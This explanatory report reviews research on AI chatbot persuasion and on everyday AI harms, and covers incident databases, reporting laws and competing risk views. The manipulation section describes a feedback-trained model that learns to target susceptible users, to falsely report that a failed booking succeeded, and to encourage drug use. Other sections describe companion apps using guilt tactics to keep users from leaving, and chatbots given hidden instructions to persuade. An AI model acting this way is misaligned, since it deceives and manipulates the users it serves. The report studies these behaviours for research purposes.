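A company or campaign can deliberately use a chatbot to change what users believe, whereas a chatbot that strengthens one person's delusion seldom does so because anyone planned it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an episode from May 2025 that made people worry about deliberate influence, in which the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

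A chatbot can come to influence its users in three ways. An operator, such as the company that runs it, can order it to do so. Training can also produce this behaviour, if a model earns more approval or longer conversations by influencing users' beliefs or feelings. Finally, a model can pick up a slant that nobody intended from the text it learned from. The first two are forms of misalignment when they work against the user, because design or training favours them. An unintended slant may not be misalignment, but it can still shift opinions.

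Most experiments deal with ordered influence, because researchers can write the order themselves.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on AI political persuasion. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. Participants then rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100. After conversations of about nine minutes, their agreement was on average 9.4 points higher than that of people who had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

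| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |

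Using personal information to tailor political messages made little difference to how persuasive they were, despite years of worry about the practice. The number of factual claims mattered much more. When the researchers told the later GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

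The same trade-off appeared elsewhere in the study. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points. They produced about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy may therefore be a side effect of fitting in as many claims as possible. A company that trains a model to win arguments could unintentionally make it state errors confidently more often.

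### Persuasion from a small model

These results matter for the plateau scenario because training a model to persuade can make up for a good deal of missing general ability. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies and the second model picked one. Llama's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching or beating an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On the study's overall trend, a 3-point gain would otherwise take nearly 80 times as much computing power in training.

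However, a version of GPT-4o chose the small model's replies, so the experiment doesn't show that someone with only a laptop could get the same result. The method also added just 0.6 points on average when the researchers applied it to leading commercial models, perhaps because those models' candidate replies were too alike. Still, persuasion could clearly improve for some time after general ability had stopped improving. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, a study of 24 models and almost 26,000 Americans, also suggests that increasing model size brings smaller and smaller gains in persuasion, at least for short written messages.

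### Contests with debaters and canvassers

AI has already passed expert level at persuasion by text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several groups of people, who competed for prizes of up to £1,000. One group was made up of debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions.

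| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, though still roughly as persuasive as a very good human debater. The AI would keep its advantage in volume even if its reasoning ability stopped improving.

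The people it persuaded were poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. Users may therefore often miss false political claims, which would mean a high *a* in the error formula from the first section.

The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised funds for the charity for years, but canvassers presumably work mostly by speaking, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage.

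Most of the effect on opinions wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected a new decision about donating.

Results from real election campaigns show effects in the same direction, but smaller. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes a study in *Nature* in which about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements in the two previous elections. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that leading models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements,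 with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during their everyday use of it, without arranging such a conversation. They built a chatbot service with web search and voice control, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks before the experiment. The researchers then divided them into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about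 basic income at the end.

| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in the share of people on the side argued for | 1 point | 21 points |
| Plausible range for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

Half a point on a five-point scale is about 12 points out of 100, so the open conversation was about as effective as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The true effect behind the 1-point figure could be zero, but a more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, showed a small effect of hidden argument.

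The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group whose chatbot had secret instructions had seen the subject mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to the service's daily news and suggested economic topics on its home page. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned.

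When the chatbot did find an opening, its argument was short. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had suggested more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but their views shifted no more. The effect probably also faded with time, since it was larger among people who had had an opening in the last 24 hours.

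The comparison between hidden and open persuasion therefore also compares a passing remark with a sustained argument. Another part of the project better separates concealment from brevity. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the hidden argument about basic income, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later. A concealed slant can be quite persuasive when the user brings up the subject.

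Hidden persuasion also had a downside for the operator. Participants in the hidden group were more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. The differences were small, and the participants knew they were in a study.

### One point across a hundred million users

If a company with 100 million users achieved the same 1-point shift, a million people would change sides. The plausible range is from 3.7 million in the intended direction to 1.6 million in the opposite direction. But this calculation omits several steps, each of which can reduce the total.

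| Step | Assumption | People who change sides |
|---|---|---|
| Simple multiplication | 1% of 100 million | 1,000,000 |
| Only opponents can be converted | Half of users already agree | 500,000 |
| Decay | The campaign stops a month before the vote, and 40% of the effect survives | 200,000 |
| Opposing messages | A rival campaign cancels half of what is left | 100,000 |
| Choice of audience | One user in ten lives where the vote is close | 10,000 |

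Velez and colleagues argued against each participant's own view (second row), so they pushed supporters of basic income against it and opponents toward it. A real campaign wants everyone on the same side, and it can't convert people who already agree with it.

The 40% comes from the 2025 experiments, in which 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The other fractions are invented. If the company continued the hidden persuasion until election day, the estimate would need no reduction for decay, because the trial measured opinion while the persuasion was still running. The trial's participants also heard ordinary news and arguments during those weeks, but they did not face a rival campaign designed to answer the chatbot.

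Even 10,000 votes can matter, because a close election can be decided by fewer. A company that knew where its users lived could try to persuade only those in places with close races, which would be harder for outsiders to notice. It could also train the model to persuade instead of just instructing it to, or slant its answers on many subjects at once. However, the trial's participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week on an issue chosen because opinions on it are fairly weak. Committed partisans who mostly use chatbots for things other than politics would probably change their views less.

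Open persuasion is limited instead by how many users take part in a persuasive conversation. At 21 points per conversation, a company would need about one user in 21 to have one to achieve the same 1-point shift. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it, since people can't accept a message they haven't received. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and that about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These are shares of conversations, so the share of users who ever discuss an election must be higher, but nobody has published it.

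Campaigns also have to pay to get voters' attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate from Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. This saving is small given that a chatbot can produce arguments almost for free.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI's success in studies has carried over to real campaigns. This is a good argument against very large effects, which someone would probably have noticed, but a weaker one against small effects. Velez and colleagues needed a randomized trial with thousands of people to detect the effect they found, and an ordinary opinion poll would miss a 1-point shift.

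### Recommendations with a sponsor

AI systems have many chances to persuade people who ask them what to buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose an e-book to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing by chance would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

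| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Score for detecting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

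Placing a sponsored book first had very little effect, but the chatbot's arguments swayed participants. Labels barely weakened the effect of those arguments, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be chance. The detection score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Some people in the labelled group may have seen the labels without thinking of them as bias, so the score probably understates what that group noticed.

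Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, as it did in the basic income trial. The effect was still large, probably because shoppers ask for a recommendation and often have no strong view about an unfamiliar book, while voters usually have a view and haven't asked for advice.

The harm in this experiment was slight. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. After learning which books were sponsored, roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book changed their minds. But the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse than the rest. A real sponsor might pay to promote something overpriced or unsuitable, and the same methods could then cost buyers much more. Salvi and colleagues say major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI products.

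### Manipulation that nobody ordered

A model may also learn to manipulate users because training rewards it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

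Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to target those users and behave well with everyone else. Training favours this because the two groups approve of different responses. Suppose the susceptible 2% approve of encouragement 90% of the time and sound advice 40%, while other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and sound advice 70%.

| The model's policy | Average approval |
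|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 69.4% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement only for the susceptible users | 70.4% |

The selective policy wins by one percentage point. A developer looking at average ratings would see a slightly better product.

The simulation made susceptible users easy to target, because their background information hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users give less obvious clues, although a chatbot with a long memory may collect many of them. Attempts to fix the problem worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed nothing unusual.

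The GPT-4o update showed that a large company trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users, but not that the model treated its most suggestible users differently. Whether any commercial model does so is still an open question, and answering it would require conversation records that only the companies have.

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, provide more direct evidence of manipulation in products on sale. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that such apps answered 37% of 1,200 farewells with one of six tactics to delay the user, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or the promise of a selfie. However, GPT-4o wrote the users' messages, and each goodbye came after only four exchanges. Replies to someone who has used an app for months could be better or worse.

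In experiments with 3,300 American adults, the tactics increased people's activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, but enjoyment did not. People stayed to find out what the chatbot would say or to object to it.

Only 12% to 23% of conversations contained a farewell in the researchers' data from the chatbots Cleverbot and Flourish and from an earlier study, though the share was over half among the most engaged users. If apps responded to 37% of those farewells with a tactic, the tactics would affect about 4% to 9% of conversations, disproportionately those of the people most attached to the app.

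The audit cannot show whether a company wrote these tactics into its instructions, rewarded them in training or used a model that had picked up clingy dialogue from fiction. Any company whose revenue depends on time spent in the app has a motive to keep them. It also has a reason to remove them, because they made people more likely to say they would quit the app or criticize it to others. Coercive or needy language did the most damage to the company, so a firm that studied its own data might drop that language and keep the milder tactics.

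### Writing assistants with a point of view

An AI writing assistant can influence people without addressing them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions affected what these people wrote and shifted the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

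Two larger experiments, with 2,582 people, confirmed this in 2026, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale, about the same as in the open conversation on basic income, and says it also appeared in people who accepted no suggestions. Most participants did not realize the assistant was biased. Mor Naaman, who worked on the study, called it "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

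*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People who write with an assistant spend less effort searching their memory for ideas and more on judging and developing the ones it suggests. Someone who rejects a suggestion has still thought about the assistant's argument, perhaps before thinking of their own.

Writing assistants avoid the problem that made the hidden chatbot fail, because the user has already chosen the subject and is thinking about it. But the researchers biased these assistants on purpose, so their experiments show what a slant can do and give little evidence of how slanted ordinary products are. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies distortion that nobody introduced on purpose, including its effect on readers. An assistant that changes how a writer's views come across can mislead readers even if the writer's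 own opinion doesn't change.

### Which safeguards fit which kind of influence

None of the available safeguards needs a more capable model, so companies and regulators could still use all of them after a plateau. Different safeguards suit different causes of harm. An instruction to be accurate is easy to add and seems to work well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could increase belief in conspiracy theories as well as reduce it. Telling a model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to spread them, and a later correction reversed the increase in belief. But an operator who wants to mislead people will not add that instruction, and it is little use against a chatbot that misleads by choosing which true facts to mention.

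Warnings about a chatbot's bias can reach users even when its operator is unwilling to help, but they can also make users discount accurate information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested a chatbot that corrected Americans' economic misconceptions. Telling some participants that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced its influence by 28%.

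Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits. A chatbot can persuade people only through what it writes, so auditors could ask it the same questions every week and look for changes in its answers. This should catch an instruction or slant that affects all users. It would probably miss manipulation aimed at 2% of users, unless the auditors also posed as lonely, credulous or easily led people.

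## What incident reports show, and rival rankings of the harms

Many AI harms reach the news, and public databases collect them. Their totals are the closest thing to a general count of AI harms, but they depend on what people notice as well as on what goes wrong. If a chatbot slightly shifted the opinions of a million people, for example, nobody could point to an event or a victim.

### How two databases find incidents

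The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts submissions from anyone. Most submissions are news articles, and human editors decide which ones describe an incident, meaning an alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, and that 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them. Most contributors come across an article and send it in.

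The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is automated. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models label the event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. An incident involves actual harm, while a hazard could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry, so an event that stays in the news can be counted several times.

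The monitor's hazards include both warnings and near misses. In early December 2026 it listed Elon Musk's remarks about human extinction as a hazard. Its incidents included a lawsuit by parents who say Google's Gemini is eroding pupils' critical thinking. The lawsuit is a rare case in which alleged skill loss led to an event that a newspaper could report.

The AIID's numbering had reached 1,828 by mid-November. The OECD monitor showed about 19,565 incidents and hazards at the start of December, up from 14,530 in the spring, of which 9,218 were incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined these two sources with a third database and removed duplicates and events without actual harm, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

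AIID entries vary widely in how much harm they represent. One entry covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people, and another covers a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Japan without injuring anyone.

### How many entries concern the everyday harms?

Of Allmendinger and colleagues' 9,001 incidents, 43% came from people deliberately misusing AI and 13% from failures of AI systems. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort AIID entries. An earlier version attributed 35% of incidents to misuse and 22% to system failures, but the tracker put misuse at 57% among incidents reported in 2025.

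Most of the tracker's misuse entries (329 of 426) are in the category "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation". This category covers people who use AI to deceive others, for instance with a cloned voice, but not chatbots that manipulate their own users.

Reading a batch of entries gives a better estimate. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that the AIID added from May to July 2026. The largest groups are scams (27) and political influence operations (25). The table sorts the entries by the harms compared here. Its numbers are approximate because the sorting relies mainly on the entries' titles.

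| Harm | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Confident error | About 19 | Invented legal citations; fictitious references in a South African policy paper; Grok calling a genuine video fake |
| Over-reliance | 3 to 5 | Wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches; a fatal crash with driver assistance reportedly on |
| Sycophancy | 3 to 5 | Chatbots that allegedly reinforced delusions or stalking |
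| Manipulation of users by the system | None clear | |
| Loss of skill | None clear | |

That is between a sixth and a fifth of the batch. At the same rate, the whole AIID would contain roughly 300 to 370 such entries, most of them about confident error. Charlotin's database of invented material in court filings has 2,334 cases, more than the AIID has for all kinds of harm combined. The AIID therefore misses most cases of even the best-documented everyday harm, and confident error may lead the table only because courts write their findings down.

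Finer breakdowns are even less reliable. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated the severity of the harms in ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language models matched the reviewers' agreed ratings about as well as the reviewers had matched each other. This shows that the models can replace the reviewers, but not that either can measure severity well.

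### What gets into a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, record it and pass the record on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition of an incident. The chances of passing each filter multiply, so small differences at each one add up to a large difference overall. To use invented numbers, if a dramatic harm has a 90% chance of passing each filter, 53% of such harms get in. If a slow, private harm has a 30% chance at each, only 0.07% do. If both harms were equally common, the dramatic one would appear in the database 729 times as often. The real gap between well-hidden and highly visible harms could easily be this large.

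Editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. Atherton noticed AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo and searched back through the local press for earlier cases. Kosovo has fewer than two million people, but it accounted for 15 of the 148 new entries, including more than half of those on political influence. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as evidence of how often incidents occur.

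News coverage can distort incident trends in either direction. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AIID incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 surpassed the 2024 total. More people were using AI over this period, and more journalists were writing about it. The OECD says incidents have recently fallen as a share of all AI news. As AI becomes routine, individual failures may stop being news, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that the resulting under-reporting outweighs the effect of greater public attention.

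Mengesha and colleagues show how much a count of entries can differ from an estimate of harm. They looked at American conversations in which people sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimated how often the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
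| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

The number of entries grew sixfold, while the estimated number of bad conversations grew by about two thirds and their share of all conversations fell by almost half. Someone who saw only the entries would conclude that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous to talk to. Mengesha and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation fell.

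The estimate of 4 million is probably too high, because it applies OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis to all chatbots and takes the rate of bad replies from OpenAI's tests on unusually difficult conversations. But even if it were a hundred times too high, there would have been 40,000 bad conversations in 2025, compared with only 12 matching entries, some of which describe tests or general warnings rather than individual cases.

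Databases can also include harm that AI may not have caused. In *State v. Smith*, decided in December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer could not explain them but said she had not used generative AI to write that part, and the court did not determine where they came from. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), a smaller tracker run by Axis Intelligence still listed the case among 48 AI incidents, although its own rules exclude judgments that leave the origin open. Nobody has shown that AI produced the citations, though the lawyer's denial doesn't rule it out.

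In medicine, harm caused by AI can be hard to distinguish from harm caused by ordinary mistakes. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 Americans a year. If AI advice raised that number by 1%, it would harm nearly 8,000 more people a year, but few of them could tell that AI was the cause. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has begun to receive claims that cite AI. Patients can bring such a claim only if they know that something went wrong and suspect that software contributed, so the number of claims will be a poor measure of how often doctors follow bad advice.

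Some harms never produce an event to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, says its method favours sudden and legally visible harms and probably under-counts dependency and subtle persuasion. An endoscopist who has become slightly worse at finding growths doesn't know which ones they missed. Voters who changed their minds after talking to a chatbot may think, perhaps correctly, that they heard a good argument. A lack of database entries for these harms is therefore not evidence that they are rare.

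### What companies have to report

New laws will not fill most of these gaps. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. They also include deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model or the theft of its weights (the numbers that define it), and cases where a model deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Neither law requires the reports to be public, and Mengesha and colleagues describe both as limited to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of developers.

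The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. Under the Act, a serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. But the duty to report covers only the most capable general-purpose models and systems the Act classes as high-risk, and the reports go to authorities, not the public.

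| Everyday harm | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer files invented citations | Not reportable | Unlikely to be reportable |
| A patient dies after a doctor follows wrong AI advice | Not reportable | Probably reportable if the tool is high-risk |
| A user dies by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it | Generally not reportable | Possibly reportable, if the chatbot runs on one of the most capable models |
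| A chatbot gives many voters the wrong deadline | Not reportable | Unlikely to be reportable |
| Flattery damages friendships, or doctors lose skill | Not reportable | Not reportable |

The table is one reading of the laws' general terms, and courts or regulators may interpret them differently. Some products are also subject to separate rules, such as the federal order on car crashes. Even so, a company could comply with all three laws while its chatbot misled millions of people in small ways.

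American securities law covers more kinds of harm, because listed companies must tell investors about significant risks. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings before and after each one. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the supply of reliable news. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

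Disclosure of over-reliance risks follows the same pattern. Tesla discloses risks from its driver-assistance systems, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap do not disclose most of the risks of over-reliance on their chatbots. This is probably because a crash can lead to a recall or a lawsuit, while over-reliance on a chatbot seldom costs the company anything. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure did fall, from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The study had to exclude unlisted companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

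### Counting conversations instead of incidents

A developer can look for harm in its own records without waiting for complaints. Mrinank Sharma, who led the 2023 study of sycophancy and human ratings, did this with colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere in *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026). They used a language model to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, to find exchanges that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, their value judgments or their actions.

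| What the conversation could distort | Rate of severe cases | Implied number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory | 1 in 1,300 | About 1,150 |
| Value judgments, for example by ruling on whether a partner is a bad person | 1 in 2,100 | About 700 |
| Actions, for example by writing a message that the user sends unchanged to a partner | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

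Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Rates were highest in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships and health. Users also rated potentially disempowering conversations higher than others, much as people do with flattering replies.

One week on one product therefore produced hundreds of times as many severe cases as the three to five sycophancy entries the AIID added in three months. The comparison is loose because the study measured the potential for harm, and most of these users may not have been harmed. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a difficult message, for example, may already know what they want to say. The researchers found signs that some users had acted on what they were told and regretted it, but a chat record seldom shows what happens afterwards.

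As with OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis, false alarms could make up much of the total. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, 750 of the 1,150 cases in the first row would be false. The study covers only consumer use of Claude, and people who use companion apps may behave very differently. It also treats each conversation separately, so it can't show whether a few people had many bad conversations or many people had one. Outsiders can't repeat the study because only the company has the records. Still, it gives a rate based on a known number of conversations, which no incident database can do.

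### Four views of which harms come first

Researchers who accept much of the same evidence rank the harms differently because they disagree about how well institutions cope and how minor harms combine.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Once a capable model exists, companies must still build products from it, and people and organisations must change how they work, which is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. This gives regulators, insurers and employers time to control accidents, much as they do with other machinery. On this view, a confident error in a hospital is a serious but familiar safety problem. Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about harms from how people and institutions use AI, including entrenched bias, lost jobs, concentrated power,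 and weaker trust and journalism.

This fits the plateau scenario well, since a plateau would give institutions even more time. But it relies on institutions standing between the technology and the person who might be hurt. A teenager or a litigant without a lawyer can take a chatbot's advice without anyone's permission. Institutions can also fail to protect people, as American hospitals did when they adopted a sepsis tool without independent tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that most people still use chatbots lightly, and that courts and legislatures have started to respond.

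In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues put the loss of human influence first. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. If AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a reason to respond to human wishes. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, because each replacement can make sense to whoever decides on it. The changes also reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to shape laws, which can then speed up the replacement.

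A plateau below expert level would greatly weaken this argument. Organisations would still need people to supervise the systems and do the hardest work, so those people could still bargain or refuse. A weaker version of the argument would still hold if employers replaced workers with systems that were worse but much cheaper, or if the remaining supervisors lost the skill to challenge the systems' output. Critics can also question the argument's starting point, because many institutions served the public poorly before AI.

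In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related argument. Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an accumulative one, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of trust gradually weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived brings it down. Everyday harms would then be more dangerous together than they appear individually, and ranking them one at a time would miss that danger.

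But societies also repair damage. Suppose AI adds 10 units of damage a year and society repairs a fifth of the existing damage each year. The total levels off at 50 units. If society repairs only a twentieth, it levels off at 200. Whether small harms become catastrophic therefore depends on the speed of repair and on how much damage a society can withstand, and nobody has measured either. The argument that they do is most plausible for harms that slow repair. Over-reliance and lost skill may slow it by leaving fewer people able to notice that something is wrong, and distrust may slow it by making people less willing to believe a correction.

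A fourth view is that rare, deliberate misuse outweighs everyday harm, even if AI stays below expert level. A system doesn't need to match an expert to help a novice, and one attack with a biological weapon could kill more people than years of bad advice. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The thresholds in the California and New York laws reflect the same priority.

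The case depends on how much AI raises the chance of a mass-casualty attack, which nobody knows. If AI raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in 1,000, it would add an expected 1,000 deaths a year. An increase of one in 100,000 would add 10. The size of the increase depends on how much more a novice could do with AI than with textbooks and the internet. A below-expert system might add little, particularly to the laboratory work, and errors it states as fact could ruin an attacker's plan. If AI capabilities plateaued, defenders would also have time to learn what the systems can do and prepare.

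Incident databases can't settle this dispute, even though misuse is their largest category. Most of those entries are scams and fake images, which are common crimes rather than rare catastrophes. Bengio and colleagues say that such misuse is well documented but that systematic data on its frequency and severity remain limited. Misuse also differs from most of the harms compared here, because a system that writes a convincing scam message is usually doing what its user asked. Better alignment with users would not prevent such misuse and could make it easier, unless developers also trained the system to refuse.
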